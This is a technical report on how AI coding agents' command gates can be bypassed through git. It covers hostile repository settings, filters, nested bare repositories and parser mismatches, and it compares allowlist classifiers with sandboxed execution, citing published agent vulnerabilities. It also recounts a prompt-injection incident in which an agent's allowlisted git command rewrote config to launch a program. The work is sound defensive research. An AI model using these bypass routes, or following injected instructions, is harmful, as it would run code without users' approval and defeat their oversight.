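# Classifying git commands as safe versus running them with isolated configuration in a sandbox

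## How a read-only git command can run a program

Git is a version control system, a program that records the history of a set of files so that people can see what changed, return to an earlier state and merge each other's work. AI coding agents are programs in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands on a developer's machine. They use `git status` to learn which files have changed, `git diff` to see the changes line by line and `git log` to read the history, often several times in one task. These commands appear only to report information, so agents commonly run them without asking the user.

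Git reads some of its settings from the repository it is working on. Those settings can name programs, which git starts during ordinary work with the user's own access to files and the network. Whoever supplied the repository can therefore choose what runs when an agent calls `git status`. One defence is to predict, from the command and the repository's files, whether git will start an unwanted program. The other is to let git run, but first stop it from using the repository's settings and have the operating system restrict what git and any program it still starts can do.

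### What a repository contains

The *working tree* is the directory of files that a developer edits. It contains the *git directory*, usually named `.git`, where git keeps its own records. According to Git's manual, these records include a compressed database of the project's whole history, pointers into that history such as branches and tags, and a file named *index*. The index lists every path that git tracks. For each path, it records which stored content belongs there, plus the file's size, last modification time and a few similar values. If a file's size and modification time still match the index, git can treat the file as unchanged without opening it.

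The git directory also holds settings. Git's *CONFIGURATION FILE* reference describes a file for the one repository, a file in the user's home directory and a file for the whole machine. The repository's own settings, called its *local configuration*, override those in the user's file. The *effective configuration* is what git acts on in a given run, after combining all the files with any settings from the command line and the environment.

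Git also runs *hooks*, which are programs it starts at certain points in its work. According to Git's page on hooks, git looks for them by default in a subdirectory of the git directory and ignores any that don't have the executable bit set.

### Why agents do not ask

Every coding agent has a *command gate*, which decides whether to run a proposed command immediately, ask the user to approve it (*escalation*), or refuse it. Escalating every `git status` would interrupt the user too often, so designers list commands that can run without approval.

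*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), a paper on containing coding agents that an attacker has already taken over, gives "allow git status" as a typical rule of this sort. Commey's prototype lets `status`, `diff`, `log`, `show` and a few others through without approval and holds `commit`, `push`, `checkout` and anything else that changes history or the working tree. This is a sensible way to divide git's commands by purpose. Commey objects, however, that approval under such lists applies to a name, the text of the command, while the effect depends on something git selects later, such as the configuration file it finds.

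### One `git status`, step by step

According to its documentation page, `git status` shows how the index differs from the latest commit, how the working tree differs from the index, and which files git does not track. Git has to do a fair amount of work to produce this output.

Unless the caller names a repository, git starts by looking for a git directory in the current directory and then in each parent directory in turn. So the directories on disk, not the text of `git status`, determine which repository's settings apply.

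Next, before any other program has run, git reads and merges the configuration from the machine's file, the user's file and the git directory it has just found.

Then comes the refresh of the index. Git needs to know which tracked files may have changed, and in a project with very many files, checking each one is slow. A *file monitor* speeds this up by watching the disk and telling git where to look. Git's reference for the setting `core.fsmonitor` allows two kinds of value. The value "true" turns on a monitor that comes with git. Any other path is the location of a helper command, and git runs that command to get its list of changed files. Here a program that the repository chose can start, before git has compared a single file. (The meaning of the value has also shifted over time: versions up to 2.35.1 do not understand "true" and treat the word itself as the path of a program to run.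 The same configuration file can thus have different effects on two machines.)

Git then compares each candidate file with the index. If the size and timestamp match, it moves on. If they leave it unclear whether the file has changed, git reads the file, computes a hash and compares it with the stored one. A file's stored form can differ from its form on disk. Git supports *filters*, pairs of commands that translate between the two. Git's configuration reference defines the "clean" command as the one that converts a working-tree file to its stored form and the "smudge" command as the one that does the reverse. A project might use filters to keep large or encrypted content outside the history. Git must run the clean command before it can hash a file in its stored form, so a request to list changed files can start a second program.

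Finally, `git status` prints its report and usually writes to disk, so it is not strictly read-only. According to Git's page on `status`, the command saves the refreshed index by default so that later commands don't have to repeat the work. It holds a lock while it writes.

Some git commands that seem read-only also write to the repository's index. Woodruff (2025), in *[PATCH 1/2] describe*, a proposal to git's mailing list, reported that a build tool at his company kept leaving stale lock files behind because it ran `git describe` in the background, with an option that checks for uncommitted changes, and something sometimes killed the build halfway. He wrote a similar change for `git diff`, with a test that alters only the timestamp of a tracked file, runs `git diff`, and finds that the index file's timestamp has changed. Junio Hamano, git's maintainer, replied that such commands refresh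 the index to give correct answers. Jeff King, another git developer, said the discussion had conflated refreshing the index in memory, which the answer requires, with writing it back, which is unnecessary. He granted that a conceptually read-only command can confuse people if it takes locks or modifies the repository's state, but he and Hamano were both reluctant to change the default.

King's distinction also matters for security, although King was not discussing security. Git's `--no-optional-locks` option makes `status` skip writing the index, but git still refreshes the index in memory, and that refresh calls the file monitor and the filters. An agent that sets the option therefore doesn't prevent those programs from running.

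### The four inputs

What a git command does depends on four inputs. A gate that looks only at the command's text sees one of them.

- **Arguments.** Besides the subcommand there are global options that point git at another directory or another repository, and one, `-c`, that sets any configuration value for a single run and overrides the files. Some subcommands accept options that write output to a file.
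- **Environment.** Environment variables can redirect git to a different git directory or to different configuration files. Several name programs outright: Git's manual describes one that replaces the built-in comparison of files with an external program, and others that set the pager, the editor or the command for remote connections.
- **Configuration, with hooks.** These belong together because a setting, `core.hooksPath`, can move the hooks directory anywhere, so a gate that checks only the default location may miss the hooks that git will run.
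- **Attributes files.** An attributes file, usually `.gitattributes`, gives properties to paths by pattern, for instance that all files with a certain ending are binary or should pass through a certain filter. Git's page on attributes gives the order of precedence: a file inside the git directory comes first, then the attributes files in the working tree, nearest directory first, and last the user's and the machine's.

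The user or the agent's maker normally controls the environment, and the agent writes the arguments. The other two inputs come largely from the repository, and whoever built it wrote them.

### Settings with fixed names and settings the repository names

An *executable setting* is a configuration key whose value names a program that git will run. Some of these keys have the same name in every repository. Others, called *repository-named settings*, contain a name that the repository chooses. The attributes file assigns a filter or diff driver to certain paths by name, and the configuration defines which command that name runs.

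| Setting | Who picks the key's name | What git starts |
|---|---|---|
| `core.fsmonitor` | git | a helper that lists changed files, on refreshing the index |
| `core.sshCommand` | git | a replacement for `ssh`, on fetching or pushing |
| `core.gitProxy` | git | a command to reach the server, on fetching over git's own protocol |
| `filter.<name>.clean`, `.smudge`, `.process` | the repository | a converter between disk form and stored form |
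| `diff.<name>.command`, `.textconv` | the repository | a comparison program, or a converter to readable text |
| `merge.<name>.driver` | the repository | a program that merges versions of one file |

Some of these are irrelevant to inspection commands. For example, `git status` doesn't use a merge driver. But `git diff` and the whole `git log` family run text converters when they show changes to file contents. Network settings can matter too, because git can work with a repository that lacks some of its objects and fetch the missing ones on demand. In such a repository, a command that only displays history can open a network connection unless the caller turns off on-demand fetching.

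A caller who knows that `core.fsmonitor` exists can override it on the command line, and the override takes precedence over anything in the repository. The caller can't do this for a key whose name the attacker invented, because nobody can list that name in advance. Commey found this limit in his prototype, which pins 14 settings to harmless values whenever it runs git. When he removed the operating-system sandbox from around git but kept the pinned settings, a clean filter defined by the repository still ran.

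An attributes file alone cannot introduce a command. If it names a filter that no configuration defines, git passes the content through unchanged and reports no error. The attribute has an effect only if some configuration, such as the user's own, defines a filter of that name.

### The rule in git's manual

In the "Security" section of Git's manual, Git's developers say it is generally safe to clone a remote repository with untrusted content and inspect it with commands such as `git log`, because cloning copies neither configuration nor hooks. They consider it unsafe to run git commands in a git directory that itself came from an untrusted source, or in the working tree around it, because git will execute the commands in that directory's configuration and hooks. They advise anyone who already has such a directory to clone it with an option that avoids git's shortcut for local copies, and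 to work in the clone.

Even cloning an untrusted directory carries some risk, because git has to run its server-side program, `upload-pack`, on that directory. The developers restrict what `upload-pack` will execute there, but they warn that it still has a large attack surface. In Git's *docs* commit on untrusted git directories, King also added to the `upload-pack` page the general rule that most git commands should not be run in an untrusted git directory.

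For an agent, then, it matters how the directory got onto the disk. It may have been cloned from a known server, but it may also have come from an archive, which can contain a complete git directory. Git refuses by default to run in a repository that another user owns, but a developer who unpacks an archive owns every file in it, so the check passes. The check exists largely to stop attacks on shared machines, where an attacker can create a repository high up in the directory tree and git may find it when it searches parent directories. Git's developers mention the case of a shell prompt that calls git automatically.

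A repository can also contain a *bare* repository, which is one without a working tree. Git recognises a bare repository by its contents, which Commey lists as a `HEAD` file, an `objects` directory and a `refs` directory, under a parent directory of any name. The outer repository tracks these as ordinary files, so cloning it also copies them, including the nested repository's configuration. Git's configuration reference warns of attacks in which someone clones such a project and runs git inside the nested directory. The rule that cloning is safe therefore applies only to the clone's own git directory, not to directories deeper down.

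The last route is the agent itself. Agents read issues, web pages and documentation, and an instruction hidden in such text (a *prompt injection*) may lead the model to do what the text's writer wants. Commey recounts an incident in which an agent's allowlist admitted a `git show` with an option that sends output to a file. The command overwrote the repository's configuration, and the next routine `git diff` started a program specified in the new configuration. Both commands were on the list of harmless ones, and the repository had been clean when the user cloned it.

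### The attacker, the policy and the two designs

In this report, a *hostile repository* is a working tree and git directory in which an attacker may have written every file, including configuration, hooks, attributes, the index and any programs among the source files. The attacker may also have some influence, through prompt injection, over the commands the agent proposes. The attacker does not control the user's own configuration, the machine's configuration, the git program or the operating system's kernel. Git's developers make much the same distinction. They treat system, per-user and command-line settings as *protected configuration*, the only places from which git accepts certain security settings, because they reason that an attacker who controls those can do plenty of harm without git's help. They leave local configuration unprotected because an attacker can gain control of it fairly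 easily.

To judge a defence against this attacker, we need to state what an unapproved command may do. This report uses the following *effect policy*. The command may read the repository, git's own installation and the user's git settings. It may write only the refreshed index and its lock file. It may not open network connections. If it starts a program that the repository specifies, the same limits apply to that program.

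The policy restricts effects, so a hostile filter that starts but can do nothing does not violate it. The policy doesn't forbid the start itself because that stricter rule, though reasonable, would decide the comparison in advance against any design that relies on confinement. It allows only limited writing because a file that looks harmless when a command writes it may do damage hours later, when an editor or another git command running without any restrictions reads it and acts on its contents. Such a *deferred effect* violates the policy just as an immediate one does.

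A defence is *sound* if it never lets through a command whose effects break the policy. One counterexample refutes a claim of soundness, but blocking any number of attacks does not prove it. A gate that sends every command to the user for approval is perfectly sound, but users would turn it off, so an evaluation must also count needless prompts.

The first of the two designs is *static classification*. Before the command runs, the gate analyses its text and the environment, configuration and attributes that git will read, to determine whether any executable setting would take effect. If none would, the command runs normally. The gate must interpret these inputs the same way as the installed version of git.

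In *isolated execution*, the agent runs git without first predicting what the command will do. It neutralises configuration and hooks as far as possible and runs git inside a sandbox, where the operating system blocks writes, connections and new programs that the policy does not allow. This design can tolerate an overlooked setting if the sandbox's limits match the policy and git still gives useful answers within them.

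Suppose someone sends a developer an archive of a small image-processing library and asks for a bug fix. The developer unpacks it and starts an agent in the directory. The archive includes a git directory with a plausible history, and its local configuration sets `core.fsmonitor`, the file monitor, to a script from the archive. An attributes file in the working tree assigns every image a filter whose name the attacker made up, and the local configuration defines a clean command for that filter. Nothing else is unusual, and the ownership check passes because the developer owns the files.

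The agent first runs `git status`. Git starts the monitor script when it refreshes the index. The setting that specifies this script is the one behind the GitSpawn disclosures, which affected seven agents. Git starts the filter if it needs to hash an image, which is likely just after unpacking because the times and other values in the index still describe files on the attacker's machine. A gate can look for the monitor under a key it knows, or override it, but to find the filter it must read what the attacker wrote. If the developer had received a fresh clone of the same project, it would have included the attributes file but neither command.

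## The case for judging the command line

A gate has to determine from the command's text which subcommand git will run, which directory it will run in, and which settings the command overrides before it can predict what git will do with a repository's settings. Static classification therefore starts with the command line, and many gates in use examine nothing else.

### Advantages of deciding before the command runs

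A classifier is ordinary code. It needs no administrator rights and no help from the kernel, whereas Linux, macOS and Windows each confine programs in their own way, and many containers don't let a program set up a further sandbox inside them. A developer can ship one classifier for all three systems and get the same verdict for the same text. (The tools it describes may still differ. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, had to drop three commands from a test set because they used options that only the macOS versions of the tools accept.)

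Judging the command line also makes it possible to explain why a command was blocked. Li's paper compares the checkers of eight coding agents with what a real shell does, then presents a static gate called ShellPlan. When ShellPlan blocks a command, it returns a code for the reason, such as that `uniq`, a tool that drops repeated lines, received more than one operand (a word, such as a file name, that is neither an option nor an option's value). A sandbox usually returns only an error from the program that was blocked. In 54 harmless test runs, ShellPlan blocked at least one command and no human was there to approve it. The agents changed their command in 38 of these runs and finished the task in 36. Li did not test refusals without codes, so it is unclear how much the codes helped.

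An approved command also runs as the agent wrote it. The user's filters and text converters keep working, and the agent gets the same output the user would get in a terminal. Li ran 343 commands that ShellPlan had admitted from recorded agent sessions through both ShellPlan and Bash, the usual Linux shell, in the same state, and the outputs were identical down to the byte. The decision is also fast, taking a median of 0.035 milliseconds per command on one of Li's test sets.

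### How git reads its arguments

The shell interprets a command line before git does, splitting it into words, removing quotes and expanding wildcards and variables. In an example from git's page on command-line conventions, the shell replaces the pattern in `git restore *.c` with the names of matching files in the directory, whereas with `git restore \*.c` git receives the pattern itself and matches it against the index. A gate that judges the text has to imitate both programs, and mistakes in either imitation can be serious. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, attributes a bypass of the read-only check in Anthropic's agent Claude Code to errors in parsing shell commands and short options. The bypass allowed arbitrary code execution until version 1.0.93.

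Git first parses any options that come before the subcommand. Its synopsis lists about twenty, including `-C`, which changes directory, and `-c`, which sets a configuration value. Both take their value from the next word, so the subcommand can be the second word of the command or the eighth, and simple prefix matching fails. According to OpenAI's documentation for its agent Codex, a rule's pattern must be an exact prefix of the command, and the documentation includes an example in which an option placed before the subcommand prevents the match. Such a mismatch causes a needless prompt when the rule permits the command, and a rule meant to forbid the command fails to block it. OpenAI's *fix* for the git rules in Codex had to cover branch deletions that the gate missed when a global option came first.

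The subcommand may also be an *alias*, a name that the configuration defines as shorthand for other text. According to Git's configuration reference, the text can begin with an option such as `-c`, and if it starts with an exclamation mark, Git passes it to a shell. A hostile repository can define any number of aliases, but Git ignores any that share a name with an existing command. When a user complained on the Git mailing list (2025) that his alias for `stash` had no effect, Git's maintainer pointed him to this rule. The rule helps a gate considerably, since nobody can redefine `status`. However, newer versions of Git let an alias take the name of a deprecated built-in command, so a gate that lists such a command as safe can be wrong on those versions. Git also treats any program on the search path whose name begins with `git-` as a command. Since both aliases and these programs can add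 subcommands, a gate should escalate any subcommand it doesn't recognize.

A subcommand's own options can be written in several ways. Many git commands accept any unambiguous prefix of a long option, so `git commit --amen` works like `--amend` until a later version adds another option that starts the same way. They also let the caller bundle short options, as in `git clean -fdx`, so a gate that looks for `-d` as a separate word would miss it. OpenAI's fix lists deletion flags inside such bundles among the forms that needed attention. Only commands that use git's newer option parser are guaranteed to accept these forms, so the gate needs to record which commands use it.

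Options that take values cause subtler errors. A caller can attach a mandatory value to its option or put it in the next word, but must attach an optional value. Git's own example of getting this wrong is `git describe --abbrev 10 HEAD`, where the writer meant `10` as the value of `--abbrev` but git treats it as something to describe. A gate that also reads `10` as the option's value counts only `HEAD` as an operand, while git counts both `10` and `HEAD`.

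Revisions (commits, branches, tags) come next, followed by paths. A double dash separates them, and git treats everything after it as a path. Without it, git infers which words are revisions and which are paths, and stops with an error if a word could be either. The result depends on which files exist, so the text alone doesn't always determine what a word means. In commands where the double dash separates revisions from paths, it can't also mark the end of the options, so git has a separate marker for that, `--end-of-options`.

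Some subcommands read or write depending on their arguments. `git branch` lists branches, `git branch <name>` creates one, and `git branch -d <name>` deletes one. `git remote -v` shows the servers a repository is connected to, while `git remote add` changes the configuration. `git config <key>` prints the key's value, and `git config <key> <value>` stores a new one, which might well be the path of a program. For these subcommands, a gate has to count operands as well as check options.

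Finally, the command text can set environment variables for a single run, with assignments before the word `git`. When a command-line option, an environment variable and a configuration key control the same setting, the option overrides the variable and the variable overrides the key. Several options have an equivalent variable, so a command can get around a gate that checks only for the option by setting the variable instead.

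### One harmless command, word by word

Suppose the agent working on the image-processing library wants to see the latest changes to a guide in its `docs` directory. It proposes:

`LC_ALL=C git -C docs --no-pager log -n 5 --oneline main -- guide.md`

| Word | What it does | What the gate has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| `LC_ALL=C` | the shell sets a variable that selects plain English messages | this variable is harmless, but others can name programs or files |
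| `git` | names the program | which file on disk the shell will find under that name |
| `-C` | global option: change directory first | its value is the next word |
| `docs` | value of `-C` | git will look for a repository from here |
| `--no-pager` | global option: print directly, without a paging program | it has no value |
| `log` | the subcommand | the options of `git log` apply from here on |
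| `-n` | limits the number of commits | its value may be the next word |
| `5` | value of `-n` | it is not an operand |
| `--oneline` | prints each commit on one line | it has no value |
| `main` | a revision, because it stands before the double dash | it is an operand |
| `--` | ends the revisions | no later word can be an option |
| `guide.md` | a path | it is relative to `docs` |

A gate with a correct table of options can establish that a command contains no instruction to write a file or start a program. If the table failed to list `-C` as taking a value, the gate would mistake the `docs` in `-C docs` for the subcommand, fail to recognise it, and prompt the user, which is annoying but safe. The dangerous error is to list an option as taking a value when it doesn't, because the gate then skips the next word while git acts on it.

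The `docs` argument raises a different problem. If that directory contained its own git directory, git would use the settings there, so a gate must look for and check any such settings before approving the command. ShellPlan instead escalates any command that uses `-C`, so it would ask the user about this one.

### Listing the dangerous options or the safe ones

The crudest rule for accepting a command, once the gate has read its words, is to check only the subcommand's name. Pillar Security found that Codex, before version 0.95.0, automatically approved a supposedly read-only git subcommand that could write a file. The vulnerability record *WS-2026-0013* (2026) attributes the flaw to an allowlist that ignored arguments and lists inspecting them as the remedy.

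A gate can inspect arguments in two ways. With a *blocklist*, it rejects listed dangerous options and accepts the rest. With a *positive specification*, it accepts only listed options for each tool, checks which of them take values and how many operands may follow, and escalates everything else. Real gates often mix the two. Docs.rs' *Module command_safety*, which documents a library that follows Codex's design, describes an allowlist of git subcommands (`branch`, `status` and `log`) together with blocklists of options. OpenAI's documentation says that Codex, in the mode that asks about untrusted commands, runs known-safe reads automatically and requires approval for git options that write output or override configuration. Pillar Security also suggests explicitly blocking dangerous options as one possible fix.

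A blocklist's author has to think of every command that should be blocked. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) measures how often authors manage this. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, in which users forbid an agent certain shell commands outright, from projects on GitHub. The lists were written for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode and contain 13,332 rules in total. The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, Chen and Lin checked whether it blocked all the others that can perform it.

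To find the others, they gave a language model the documentation for each program on a standard Debian Linux system and used it to generate command-line arguments that might perform the operation. They ran every candidate in a sandbox on files containing newly generated marker text and checked the result. A candidate for reading a file passed only if the marker appeared in the output. They returned failed candidates to the model with the error message, for up to five rounds.

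Among lists that blocked at least one way of performing an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% left another way open, depending on the operation. Lists from projects with more than a thousand GitHub stars did better on some operations, but the rate was at least 44% in every group of projects. Even Anthropic's list in Claude Code's automatic mode, which sends commands that can execute arbitrary code to a further check, omitted a standard text-processing tool that can start a shell.

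Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why blocklists miss commands. The first was that people who write the lists don't know about them, and less widely used programs were more likely to get past the lists for six of the seven operations, all but deletion. The second was that people leave a program off because they need it for something else. Programs that can perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for programs that perform only one. The third, that these abilities are obscure, failed, because most of the overlooked commands have short everyday help pages that mention the operation. Some operations would take a lot of work to block completely. The average list would need 217 more commands to block reading, though only three to block permission changes.

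Chen and Lin infer what a list is meant to prevent from the commands it blocks. They therefore count an author who only wanted to guard against a careless `rm` as having failed to block deletion, so the share of authors who are wrong about their own protection is probably lower than these percentages suggest. This matters less when the concern is an attacker, who can use any unblocked route regardless of the author's intent. The model can only have found some of these routes, so in that respect the study understates the problem.

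The study counts programs rather than git options. Git's options are fewer and well documented, so a careful author could get much closer to a complete blocklist for `git log` than for "reading a file". But versatility is still a problem, since agents need `git diff` even though one of its options writes a file. New versions of git also add options. If a new option starts a program, a blocklist admits it until somebody updates the list, while a positive specification escalates it from the first day. Both kinds of list go out of date, but an outdated specification only produces more prompts, which seems to me decisive for a gate that is meant to be sound.

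### What eight checkers let through

ParseGap, the testing framework in Li's paper, measures how badly this fails in practice. Li took the unmodified checkers from eight agents (Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex) and configured each, as far as its rules allowed, to permit the same inspection tools, including six git subcommands. Li submitted each test command to the checker for a verdict and separately ran it in Bash, in an isolated container without a network, recording which programs started and which files changed. A test counts against a checker only if the checker allowed the command and the observed effects broke the policy, so allowing a malformed command that does nothing doesn't count as a failure.

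Li sorts the failures by where approval and execution part ways:

- In a *parse divergence*, the checker splits the text into different commands or words than Bash does. A defect in a parsing library, which Li describes only in outline because the vendors had not yet repaired it, concealed a whole second command from the checkers of Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI.
- In a *utility divergence*, the checker and Bash agree on every word, but a permitted tool does something harmful with its arguments. `uniq` is an example, because it treats a second file name as the place to write its output.
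- In a *confinement divergence*, the approval itself weakens the sandbox, as when an allow rule in Codex switched the sandbox off.

All eight checkers showed utility divergence. Li wrote test cases from the tools' manual pages, using only tools that the policy permits, and 55 of these had prohibited effects. Continue allowed 9 of the 55, Mistral Vibe 20, and the other six checkers between 39 and 47. Some of these cases use git, either through options that write the output of `git diff` or `git show` to a file or through a variable that turns on git's trace log. Mistral Vibe's result is discouraging for blocklists, because its developers had written special guards for 15 programs and it still allowed more than a third of the cases.

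Asking the user more often did not reliably help either. On a separate set of 161 harmless read-only commands, Codex asked the user about 37, more than any other checker, yet it allowed 39 of the 55 harmful commands.

Li chose the cases to find holes, so the result of 39 of 55 doesn't imply that 71% of real attacks would succeed. Li also had two language models drive the complete agents, and prohibited effects occurred in all 16 pairings of agent and model. In 14 of them, the agent ran under rules meant to restrict it. In the other two, both with Continue, the default settings allowed the commands. These trials show that the gates fail to stop such commands when a model proposes them. They provide little evidence of how often a model will do so, because the prompts mostly asked for the commands directly.

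Public security advisories provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Li counted 171 advisories about bypassing the approval of shell commands between July 2025 and October 2026. A single open-source agent, OpenClaw, accounts for 113 of them, and ten mainstream products account for the other 58. The count shows that the problem keeps recurring, but it can't be used to rank the products because it depends on how hard people look and how readily vendors publish.

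### Reading the command once

All eight agents approve one reading of the text and then pass the raw text to a shell, which interprets it again, possibly differently. ShellPlan, Li's reply, avoids the second reading by never passing the text to a shell. It accepts a limited subset of Bash and escalates anything outside it. It compiles the accepted text once into a plan, which is a tree of commands with their variable assignments, words and input and output redirections. If the plan passes a policy check, ShellPlan expands variables and wildcards, checks the resulting words again, and starts each program with `execve`, the system call that gives a program a ready-made list of words.

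This fixes only parse divergence. An early version of ShellPlan without specifications for individual tools still allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases, which is worse than Mistral Vibe. Git and the other tools still interpret the words they receive, so in a sense a second reading remains, and the gate has to match it.

ShellPlan does this with positive specifications for 20 tools, including git. `uniq` may take at most one operand. `git remote` may take only `-v` or no arguments, which excludes every form that changes the configuration. The specifications handle bundled short options, and the gate checks operand counts before and after it expands the words. Assignments in front of a command may set only variables for language, time zone and display, so `LC_ALL=C` in the example above is allowed but a variable that redirects git is not. ShellPlan has no specifications for interpreters such as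 Python and escalates them all, because no list of options can limit what a program in a general-purpose language does.

All of this depends on the tables being right about which options take a value. Li tested that by comparing the specifications with the installed programs across 1,213 options. There were nine mismatches over whether an option consumes the next word in the first round, and none in the final version. This seems typical of the work involved, since someone who knew exactly what to look for still got nine entries wrong, and an automatic test against the real programs found them.

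The audit covers only one version of each program (git 2.43.0, for example), and Li reports no separate figure for git's options. It also doesn't establish that every admitted option is harmless. That judgment depends on the author's understanding of the tool, backed by attack tests. Still, a vendor could rerun an audit like this for each new release of git, and could have the gate escalate everything when the installed version hasn't been audited. I can't see a comparable procedure for a blocklist, since there is no complete list of dangerous options to compare it with.

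None of this helps with the developer's first command, `git status`. The command has no options, operands or assignments, so even a perfect analysis of its text would find no problem, but running it in the unpacked image library starts the attacker's monitor script. ShellPlan therefore also checks the repository's configuration before it launches git.

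## The case for judging the repository's configuration

The effective configuration distinguishes the unpacked image library from a harmless repository, so a classifier has to work out that configuration before the command runs. It uses the directory in which the command will run, the environment, the files on disk and the installed version of git to determine which repository git will use and what value each key will have. It needs this information to tell whether the subcommand would start a program. Identifying the wrong repository makes the rest of its analysis unreliable, because it then examines settings that git never reads.

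### Finding the repository

Git's source code for this step comes down to the following procedure.

1. If the environment variable `GIT_DIR` has a value, use that path as the git directory and stop searching. The option `--git-dir` sets the same variable.
2. Otherwise, look in the current directory for an entry named `.git`. If it is a file, read the path inside it and use the git directory at that path. Such a file is a *pointer file*.
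3. If `.git` is a directory with the structure of a git directory, use it.
4. If neither applies, check whether the current directory itself has that structure. If so, it is a bare repository, and git uses it.
5. Move to the parent directory and repeat from step 2. Give up at the root of the disk, before entering any directory listed in `GIT_CEILING_DIRECTORIES`, or at the boundary to another filesystem (unless a further variable, `GIT_DISCOVERY_ACROSS_FILESYSTEM`, allows git to cross it).

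If a `.git` directory lacks the expected structure, git continues searching in the parent directory. A gate that stops at the first thing called `.git` may therefore inspect an empty directory while git reads the configuration one level up. But a malformed pointer file makes git stop with an error.

Git creates pointer files for *submodules*, which are other repositories embedded in a project, and for *linked worktrees*, which are extra working trees that share one history. But the path in a pointer file can lead anywhere on the disk. For a linked worktree, the git directory at that path refers to a second, common directory, where git reads the shared `config` file, so a gate has to follow both references.

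Git ignores relative paths in the list of ceiling directories. It resolves symbolic links in the other entries until it reaches an empty entry, and it never excludes the directory where the search starts.

Documentation isn't a reliable guide at this level of detail. A chapter on Git's website says the search walks up to the home directory or the root, looking for a `.git` directory at every step. That is good enough for a user, but a gate built from that description would miss bare repositories and stop at the home directory, although Git's code has no such rule.

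### Which repositories git refuses

Git applies up to two checks to a repository it finds by searching. Both depend on settings that git accepts only from protected configuration. Git skips both checks if the caller names the git directory through `GIT_DIR` or `--git-dir`.

| | `safe.directory` | `safe.bareRepository` |
|---|---|---|
| What git refuses | a repository whose working tree, git directory or pointer file belongs to another user | a bare repository that git found by searching, if the value is `explicit` |
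| What the setting does | lists exceptions to the refusal | turns the refusal on |
| Values | a path; a path ending in `/*` for everything below it; `*` for every repository; an empty value to clear the list so far | `all` (the default) or `explicit` |
| Where git accepts it | system, global and command scopes | system, global and command scopes |
| Built-in exemptions | git running as root under `sudo` also accepts the original user's repositories | paths that end in `.git` or lie inside `.git/worktrees/` or `.git/modules/` |

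Under the ownership refusal, git doesn't parse the configuration of a repository that someone else owns or run its hooks, according to *safe.adoc*, Git's reference text for both settings in version 2.51.0. The bare-repository refusal is off by default, although a change planned on the Git mailing list would turn it on. Choo (2022), in *[PATCH] [RFC] setup.c*, who proposed the setting, pointed out that it affects only git's search for a repository and has no effect when the caller passes `--git-dir`.

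Under git's "protected configuration" rule, git ignores the repository's values for only a handful of keys. The *Documentation* commit that defined the term named one key that fully met the definition at the time, a hook that git's server program runs when it prepares data for a clone or fetch. The commit also explains why `safe.directory` belongs with it. If git took that setting from the repository, it would be trusting the repository that the check is supposed to reject. Git still honours other dangerous settings, including `core.fsmonitor` and filters, from any scope.

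Neither check stops the image library. Its git directory isn't bare, and the ownership check only compares accounts on one machine, so it can't identify who wrote the files the developer unpacked.

### A discovery failure in Copilot CLI

GitHub (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-45033, a flaw in how its terminal agent, Copilot CLI, handled repository discovery. The attack uses a nested bare repository, which can enter a project through a pull request or a compromised dependency. When the agent runs git inside the nested repository's directory, git finds that repository before the project's own, and the `core.fsmonitor` value in its configuration starts a program without the user's approval. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10 and counted more than 15 other configuration keys with similar effects.

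A gate could have examined the project's own git directory perfectly and still have missed this, because git was no longer using that directory. Git only searches upwards for a repository, so `git status` in the project's top directory doesn't pick up a bare repository below it. The agent, or one of its search tools, has to start git from inside the nested directory, although GitHub's description suggests that any git operation passing through it is enough. A gate must therefore resolve the configuration afresh for the directory in which each command will run, rather than once when the session opens.

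GitHub's fix, in version 1.0.43, sets `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit` through environment variables. Git treats these as command scope, so it accepts the setting, and the nested repository can't override it because git ignores local values for this key. This closes only that route, and doesn't affect a nested directory actually named `.git`, which an archive can contain, or the git directory at the top of the image library.

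### Combining the settings

Once git has accepted a repository, it reads the configuration sources in a fixed order, which Git's configuration reference sets out:

1. the system file, usually `/etc/gitconfig` (system scope);
2. the user's files, `$XDG_CONFIG_HOME/git/config` and then `~/.gitconfig` (global scope);
3. `config` in the git directory (local scope);
4. `config.worktree` in the git directory, but only if the local file contains the key `extensions.worktreeConfig` (worktree scope);
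5. numbered pairs from the environment variables `GIT_CONFIG_KEY_<n>` and `GIT_CONFIG_VALUE_<n>`, up to the number in `GIT_CONFIG_COUNT` (command scope);
6. values that the caller gives with `-c` (also command scope).

Git's developers added the fourth source so that each linked worktree could have its own settings, but it also works in a repository with only one working tree. A hostile repository can therefore enable a second configuration file that a gate reading only `config` would miss.

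Any of these files can use an `include.path` entry to insert another file's contents at that point. Git resolves a relative path from the directory of the including file. Local settings can therefore be in a file outside the git directory, so a gate has to follow the reference and treat the included settings as local.

An `includeIf` entry does the same under a condition. The condition can depend on the git directory's location, the current branch's name, or a remote URL (the address of a server copy) that appears anywhere in the configuration. That URL may be in a file git hasn't read yet. According to Jonathan Tan, who proposed the URL conditions, git parses the configuration again when it reaches the first one, to collect every remote URL. It forbids files included this way from defining remote URLs, since a file could otherwise affect whether git includes it.

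The repository supplies the branch name and the remote URLs, so a hostile one can choose which of the user's conditionally included configuration files take effect, even though it can't write to the user's configuration. Suppose a developer keeps work settings, among them a filter, in a file that git includes whenever a remote URL matches the company's server. Anyone who writes a matching URL into a repository's local configuration activates the filter.

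After collecting the configuration, git uses the last value for most keys. For *multi-valued* keys, it uses all the values. In `core.gitProxy`, for example, one entry can apply to a single domain and another to the rest, so a gate that kept only the last entry would miss a program that git still runs for the first domain. The gate also has to normalise key names, because git ignores case in `core` and `fsmonitor`, but not in the middle part of a three-part key, such as the name of a filter. Git reads a key without an equals sign as true.

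### Variables that change the answer

Git's manual documents several dozen environment variables. The ones that matter most to a gate are these:

| Effect | Variables |
|---|---|
| Choose the repository or parts of it | `GIT_DIR`, `GIT_COMMON_DIR`, `GIT_WORK_TREE`, `GIT_INDEX_FILE`, `GIT_OBJECT_DIRECTORY` |
| Limit or extend the search | `GIT_CEILING_DIRECTORIES`, `GIT_DISCOVERY_ACROSS_FILESYSTEM` |
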